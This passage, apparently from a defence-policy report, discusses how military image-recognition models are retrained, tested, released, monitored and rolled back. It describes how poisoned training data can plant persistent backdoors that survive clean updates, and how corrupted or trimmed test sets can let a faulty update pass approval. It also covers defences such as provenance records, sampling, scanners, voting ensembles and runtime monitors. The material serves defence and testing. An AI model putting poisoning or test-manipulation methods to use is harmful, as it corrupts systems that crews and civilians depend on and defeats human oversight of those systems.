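*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of degrading the images of some classes with ordinary defects such as blur while leaving the labels correct. When a model trained on all the classes together, the damage stayed within the affected classes. When it learned two classes at a time and kept no old images, one bad round lowered its accuracy on both earlier and later classes. The test used everyday photographs only 32 pixels wide, so the size of the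 loss does not carry over to drones, but the comparison adds to the case for keeping the old images and training on everything together.

As a defence, Pawlak and colleagues save the weights before each round and measure how far training shifts the model's internal responses. If they shift more than in a round known to be clean, the software restores the saved weights. A mine-hunting model's responses might also shift a lot for good reasons, such as a move from the Baltic to the Red Sea, so a navy should treat a large shift as a reason to inspect the data, not as proof of poisoning.

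Later clean updates may not remove a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) describes backdoors designed to last. One of the attacks interfered with a single round of training, and the backdoor still worked at a high rate after later clean rounds, under several retraining methods.

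*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual remedies for forgetting can make backdoor attacks worse. Freezing old weights, penalising changes to them or copying the old model's outputs can preserve a backdoor along with everything else. Replaying old images can reinforce it if some are poisoned. Developers who limit negative flips by keeping version 14 close to version 13 therefore need to know that version 13 is clean. If they discover that it is not, the safer repair is to return to a version that predates the bad data and retrain from there.

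### Checking data before it enters training

Developers can return to a model version from before the deceptive data only if they know when each image arrived and where it came from. A useful record lists the drone, the time, the labeller and every later change. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, developers can then find all of that contractor's images and every model version trained on them. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a recording since the drone made it, but the recording may still show a decoy.

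Inspectors can check a random sample of each delivery. If 26 of the 2,600 new images are poisoned, a sample of about 280 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If developers first mix the delivery into the full set of 86,600, inspectors need a sample of about 9,400 for the same chance, so they should sample before the images are mixed. Sampling works only if the inspector can recognise a poisoned image, which is easy when a tank is labelled "car" but may be impossible when the label is correct and the image has been altered only faintly.

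A second labeller who cannot see the model's label gives some protection against dishonest contractors and mistakes inherited from the model. Holding new images for a week or two before training on them also helps, because a diver or another sensor may establish what the object was. The enemy would then have to keep up a deception for longer or fool more than one sensor.

Developers can also train one model with the newest data and one without, then compare them. Yan and colleagues found that two training runs on identical data disagree on several percent of images, so developers need several runs of each model to separate the effect of the new data from chance. On a test set without the trigger, a poisoned model and a clean one may agree almost perfectly. Recent unlabelled recordings are better for the comparison because they may already contain the enemy's trigger, and people need to examine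 only the images on which the models disagree.

Software can scan the training images for suspicious patterns. The TNO team's tool compresses each image and rebuilds it, because an unusual patch should rebuild badly. Given one poisoned and one clean military image, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time, but it did little better than chance on the smallest patches. Scanners can also raise many false alarms. If a scanner flagged 95% of poisoned images and 5% of clean ones, then in a set of 86,600 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 4,325 clean ones. A person would need about 12 hours to check them at ten seconds each.

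Other tools scan the finished model and try to reconstruct a trigger from its behaviour. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these tools generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern, but newer triggers can move, change with the image or be ordinary objects such as sunglasses. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. A model that labels any van with a red cross an ambulance has learned much the same kind of rule as one that labels any tank with a certain marking a truck, so a person has to decide which rule is legitimate.

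A few defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned images cannot change a model's answer. In one, developers split the training images into 100 separate groups, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned image can then affect only one vote, so if "tank" wins by 75 votes to 25, adding up to 24 poisoned images cannot change the result. But each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate, and the guarantee does not cover 25 or more poisoned images. A few hundred false images from one contractor would exceed that limit, unless developers kept each contractor's images in a single group.

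### Test data that favours a bad update

Poisoned test data can let a bad update pass testing. DoD's manual requires live fire testing to include data poisoning, which it defines as manipulation of training, validation or test data.

Suppose testers build a test set from 1,000 images recorded in the field and accept version 13's labels. One hundred of the images show covered launchers, all labelled "truck". One candidate for version 14 repeats that mistake on every launcher. Another recognises 90 of the launchers and labels the other ten "truck". Each candidate also gets 40 of the remaining 900 images wrong.

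| Candidate | Score on the faulty test | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the launcher mistake | 96% | 86% |
| Recognises most launchers | 87% | 95% |

A control board that required 95% would release the worse candidate and reject the better one. The case-by-case comparison would also mislead the board, because it would count the 90 correct launcher labels as negative flips.

An attacker can get a similar result without changing any labels by deleting difficult cases from the test set. If a model gets 60 of 1,000 images wrong and someone deletes 30 of those, its score rises from 94% to almost 97%. A hash of the approved test set would reveal a later deletion, but not labels that were already wrong when the set was approved.

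The best protection is a test set that a separate team collects, labels and stores, so that a corrupt contractor cannot alter both the training and the test images. DoD requires this in part by withholding its independent test set from developers. Separation helps less against a staged scene, because two teams that film the same decoys may both label them as real vehicles. At least some test labels should therefore come from a source other than the image, such as a diver's report or an inspection of the vehicle.

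### The price of checking

Each check delays an update that may be needed to respond to a recent enemy change. With a six-day cycle and a 14-day hold on new images, developers could still release a version every six days, but the first version trained on a new enemy vehicle would arrive after about 20 days instead of six. Until then, crews would face that vehicle with the old model.

If the enemy learns that a new vehicle leads to a rushed update with skipped checks, it has a reason to show the drones misleading examples at that moment. The chance of a faulty update then rises because the checks are gone. The earlier comparison of delay and harm leaves out this risk because it uses a fixed chance of a faulty update.

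How much data checks add to the total delay depends on what else holds up a release. Courtney reports that permission to run software on the US services' networks routinely takes three to six months. Two weeks of checking data is short by comparison, and much of it could happen during that wait. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new language models by shortening the network approval, data checks will make up a larger share of the remaining delay and become a more obvious thing to cut.

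For an urgent update, developers could train only on new images that people have confirmed from a second source, and hold the rest for the next version. Fifty confirmed pictures of a new armoured vehicle will probably teach a model less than 2,600 unchecked ones, but the army would know what the confirmed pictures show. This compromise is reasonable when one vehicle changes and the surroundings stay the same. It is much harder to apply in a new sea, where every image of the seabed is new and divers may have confirmed only a handful of mines.

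## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing an update

Some versions will enter service with undiscovered faults because they were tested on only a handful of confirmed mines or trained on only fifty pictures of a new vehicle. An army can limit the harm by giving a new version to a few crews first and keeping an earlier version ready to load.

### From silent trial to full release

In a silent trial, the new version runs beside the old one on live images, but crews see only the old version's labels. Suppose version 13 runs this way on the reconnaissance drones for a week, and the two versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 vehicles. Analysts label those 300 and count the negative flips. Engineers also check that version 13 keeps up with the camera. If the flight computer can't run two models, engineers can run version 13 on the recorded video after landing.

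Mistakes that both versions make don't show up as disagreements. The drone also points its camera at whatever version 12 detects, so it never takes closer images of objects that only version 13 detects. Crews don't see the new labels, so the trial provides no evidence about how they will react to them.

The next stage puts version 13 on, say, four of the 40 drones. A small release like this helps more when errors take longer to confirm. Suppose each drone sees 50 vehicles a day and the new version makes one serious error per 1,000 vehicles. If crews noticed every error at once, they would stop the release after the first one, whether it was on four drones or 40. But if confirming an error takes a week, four drones make about 1.4 more errors in that week, and 40 drones make about 14.

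A small release also provides evidence slowly. By the rule of three, four drones need 15 days without a serious error to show that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000. A six-day cycle without one shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 400.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI-controlled machines, recommends making tests more realistic and increasing exposure gradually, up to a limited pilot. It warns that a system may have no recorded harm because of limited use, cautious operators or chance. For example, four drones may cause no harm during a week over quiet farmland because no ambulance drove past.

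DoD's testing manual does not appear to set release stages or stopping rules, but a programme could write its own:

| Stage | What testers measure | Who decides | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Negative flips among the disagreements; speed; crashes | Control board, on the testers' report | Too many lost ambulances, or a computer that falls behind |
| Four drones | Crews' corrections; false alarms per hour; an independent check of sampled images, including some without detections | Control board and the unit's commander | Errors above the tested rate; any crew can suspend use |
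| Wider release | The same measures for each sensor, place and kind of weather | Control board, one group of drones at a time | A limit crossed in any one condition |
| Rollback | Which drones have gone back; which past detections need rechecking | Duty officer at once, with a later review by the board | An old version that no longer meets its own limits |

The board should fix these limits before the silent trial, because a commander who already relies on the new version will find reasons to keep it.

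### A simple program that can overrule the model

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs in service and can block them. Zheng and colleagues recommend building it into a simplex architecture, in which a simpler, verified component takes over from the learned one when the monitor detects a violation. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes this kind of arrangement as run-time assurance.

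For example, a small program can check four conditions before a gun defending an air base fires at a drone: the target is inside a marked sector, the commander has closed the airspace at that hour, the recogniser's label is on the permitted list, and an operator has approved. If any check fails, the gun does not fire. The program only compares numbers and list entries, so engineers can test every branch and have it certified like ordinary software. The limits on area, time and target class stay fixed while developers retrain the recogniser every week.

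This works only if the recogniser cannot bypass the checks and its messages keep the same meaning. Zheng and colleagues want the interface to define the vocabulary of objects, the coordinate system, the units and the timing. Suppose class 7 meant "drone" in the old version and an update renumbers the classes so that 7 means "helicopter". The certified program, though unchanged, will then let the gun fire at helicopters.

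The program also can't catch a wrong label within the permitted limits. If the recogniser labels a gull "drone" inside the sector at the permitted hour, every automatic check passes, and only the operator can stop the shot. Suppose the recogniser mislabels 100 objects a month and 70 of them are outside the limits. The program blocks those 70 and lets the other 30 through. If an update doubles the errors, 60 get through. A second sensor, such as a radar that measures speed, could catch some of them, but the program can do nothing about a drone that the recogniser never detected.

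*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what engineers should specify for each monitor: the assumption, the signal, the limit, the response with its deadline, and the person who resolves the event. For the sector check, the assumption might be that the gun's position is accurate to ten metres. The signal is the distance between the gun's satellite navigation position and its surveyed position. If it exceeds ten metres, the program blocks firing within a tenth of a second, and the battery commander decides when to resume.

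According to the survey, stopping is not always safe. A gun that holds fire because of a faulty position reading may let a real attack through, so the crew needs another way to defend the base.

### Detecting drift

One common measure of data drift, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring. It compares how a model's scores spread over several bands now with how they spread in the approval test:

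index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a mine-hunting vehicle moves from the Baltic to a new strait:

| Score | Share in Baltic test | Share in new strait | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Above 0.7 | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |

The total is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift, so this result warrants investigation. The navy could send divers to more of the contacts in the middle band, which contributed most to the total.

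The index needs no labels, so the vehicle can calculate it on board, but without labels it cannot measure errors. Simpson's missile recogniser kept giving high confidence scores while it was mostly wrong, and an index based on those scores might have stayed near zero. The index also would not shift if an enemy covered launchers so that they scored like ordinary trucks. A harmless change in the seabed might shift it a lot.

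Measuring errors directly requires knowing the true outcomes. Suppose analysts investigate 200 detections and reach a result for only 40, of which 34 were right, two were wrong and four are in dispute. Among those 40, the error rate is between 5% and 15%, depending on the disputed cases. For all 200 it could be anywhere from 1% to 83%, because the other 160 could all be right or all be wrong. Analysts can narrow that range only by assuming that the unresolved cases resemble the resolved ones, which is doubtful when the resolved ones are those near friendly lines.

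### Why operators' approvals are poor ground truth

Operators' approvals arrive within seconds, but developers who count each one as a correct detection can underestimate a loss of accuracy, because operators also approve some wrong labels. Suppose operators approve 95% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, they approve 88% of its labels. If an update cuts its accuracy by ten points, to 70%, they still approve 84.5%, a fall of only 3.5 points.

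Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, measured how often people wrongly accept a model's suggestions. They asked 252 people recruited online to use face-recognition software to search American Civil War portraits for other photographs of the same person. In searches that contained a correct match, about one in five of the photographs that users accepted showed someone else. A log that counted every accepted photograph as a correct match would have missed all of these errors.

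A second operator is only a limited check on the model's errors. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams in virtual reality, argues that a misleading AI can lead several operators to make the same errors and be confident in their wrong answers. The second operator should therefore label the image before seeing the model's or the first operator's answer.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in supposedly AI-generated output and counting how many the operators report. In the example above, a drill could measure the 60% figure, which testers could combine with the approval rate to roughly estimate the model's accuracy. The estimate would be too high if the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones. Drills belong in exercises, where nobody can act on a planted target.

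### Automation bias among soldiers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may accept a wrong label, or fail to look for a vehicle because the software raised no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Good military evidence is scarce. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target-identification task. The cadets made a first identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 similar members of the public in nine countries.

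This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers completing a survey for a little course credit, not tired crews handling dozens of detections an hour. They may also still have been biased, even if less so than the public, and the study cannot show that military training caused the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An update that makes a model more accurate may therefore lead crews to check it less and miss more of the remaining errors. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

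### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Experienced crews learn where a model fails and check those cases themselves, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective, helped by a software assistant that recommended an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead give up the reward to get an answer that was always correct.

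At first the assistant was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. The teams earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they earned less than teams whose assistant had stayed at 80%.

Under these payments, a more accurate assistant can lower a worker's earnings. If the old assistant fails only on the 20 blue squares among 100 objects, a worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. The new assistant makes 15 errors, none on blue squares. If the worker still rejects its answers on blue squares and accepts the rest, 65 accepted answers are right and 15 are wrong, and earnings fall to 20 cents.

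Workers in the game saw the result of every decision, so they could learn the new pattern and recover. Targeting crews often never learn the results of their decisions, so they could take much longer to recover.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. It equals one minus the flip rate as Sheng and Lu define it. In one test, a model trained on 5,000 cases to predict hospital deaths replaced one trained on 200. The new model was better overall but got only 40% of the old one's correct answers right. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the idea by fitting the penalty to each user, which in an army would mean many more versions to test.

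The study by Mohanty and colleagues is the closest later test, although it is not a replication. The researchers switched users between an old and a much better face-recognition model without telling them. Only 49% of users' judgments about whether the model had changed were correct, about the same as guessing. The new model found 76% of the correct matches, up from 54%, but the share that users picked out of the results they saw rose only from 56% to 63%, and they accepted wrong photographs about as often as before. The better model did not make the team worse in this experiment, but users benefited from only part of the improvement.

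### What to tell crews at each release

Users need more than a notice that an update has arrived. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a software agent in a simple game and then judge whether its new version was better. The researchers warned them that an update could do harm. Participants recognised a harmful update only 42.0% of the time when they saw both versions replay the situation they had just corrected, but 72.7% of the time when they saw the situation in which the versions' scores differed most.

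The game was far simpler than a drone feed and the participants were not experts, but the result suggests how to brief crews. A demonstration of version 13 labelling the new armoured ambulance correctly would show only the intended improvement. Crews also need to see the personnel carriers that version 12 recognised and version 13 does not. For each release they should receive:

- the version number, and which units still use the old one
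- what the new version does better
- what it now gets wrong that the old one got right, with examples from both side by side
- the sensors, places and weather for which it has approval, and known gaps such as snow
- any change to the threshold, the class list or the display
- how to report an error, and who can order a return to the old version

Under DoD's manual, operational testing covers users' ability to predict what a system will do, including when the system leaves the conditions it can handle. Testers could check this at each release by showing crews 20 new images and asking which ones version 13 will label correctly. A crew that still expects version 12's mistakes needs more practice before it relies on the new labels.

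### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback is quick when the old version is ready and every unit is within reach, as most airlines found when they reloaded the A320's earlier software. A drone unit under jamming may not receive the order to roll back. Each drone should therefore carry the previous approved version, with its threshold and preprocessing settings, so that a crew can restore it on the ground without a network. The drone should accept only a signed rollback order, or an enemy could force it back to a version with a known weakness.

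An expiry date on a model's approval can stop a drone that nobody can reach from relying on an old approval indefinitely. Version 13, for example, might lose its approval after 14 days unless the drone receives a renewal. But an enemy who jams the link for two weeks could take the recogniser out of service across the fleet. Instead of shutting the model off when its approval expires, it would be safer to let the drone keep using it to point the camera while a person identifies every vehicle.

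If the order to return to version 12 reaches only 22 of the 25 drones running version 13, headquarters has to accept messages with either 12 or 13 classes and treat labels from the other three drones as suspect. Loading version 12 also does not correct the detections that version 13 has already sent. Someone has to find those entries in target lists by their version number and check them again, and developers have to keep version 13's labels out of the next training set.

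*War Elephants* (2024) argues that if every device runs the same model, an adversary needs only one exploit to defeat them all. It proposes that operators choose among models with different designs or training data. This could limit the damage from one deception, but testers would have to validate every model and crews would have to learn the weaknesses of each. A half-finished rollback can also leave several versions in service by accident. This creates the same extra work, and the versions may be too alike to offer much protection.

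Withdrawing an update is hardest when the earlier version has also become unsafe, perhaps because the enemy has changed its vehicles. The duty officer should then compare both versions on the latest confirmed images, even if there are few, and restrict the system if neither version meets its limits.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises stating separate limits for such a reduced mode, because it differs from normal operation in more than performance. The mode also requires enough people to check the detections. If 25 drones each produce 40 detections an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to identify each vehicle, at least nine people must be working at all times. A unit with three analysts would have to ground most of its drones or leave most detections unchecked, so the commander needs to know before the release how many drones the unit can operate without a trusted model.
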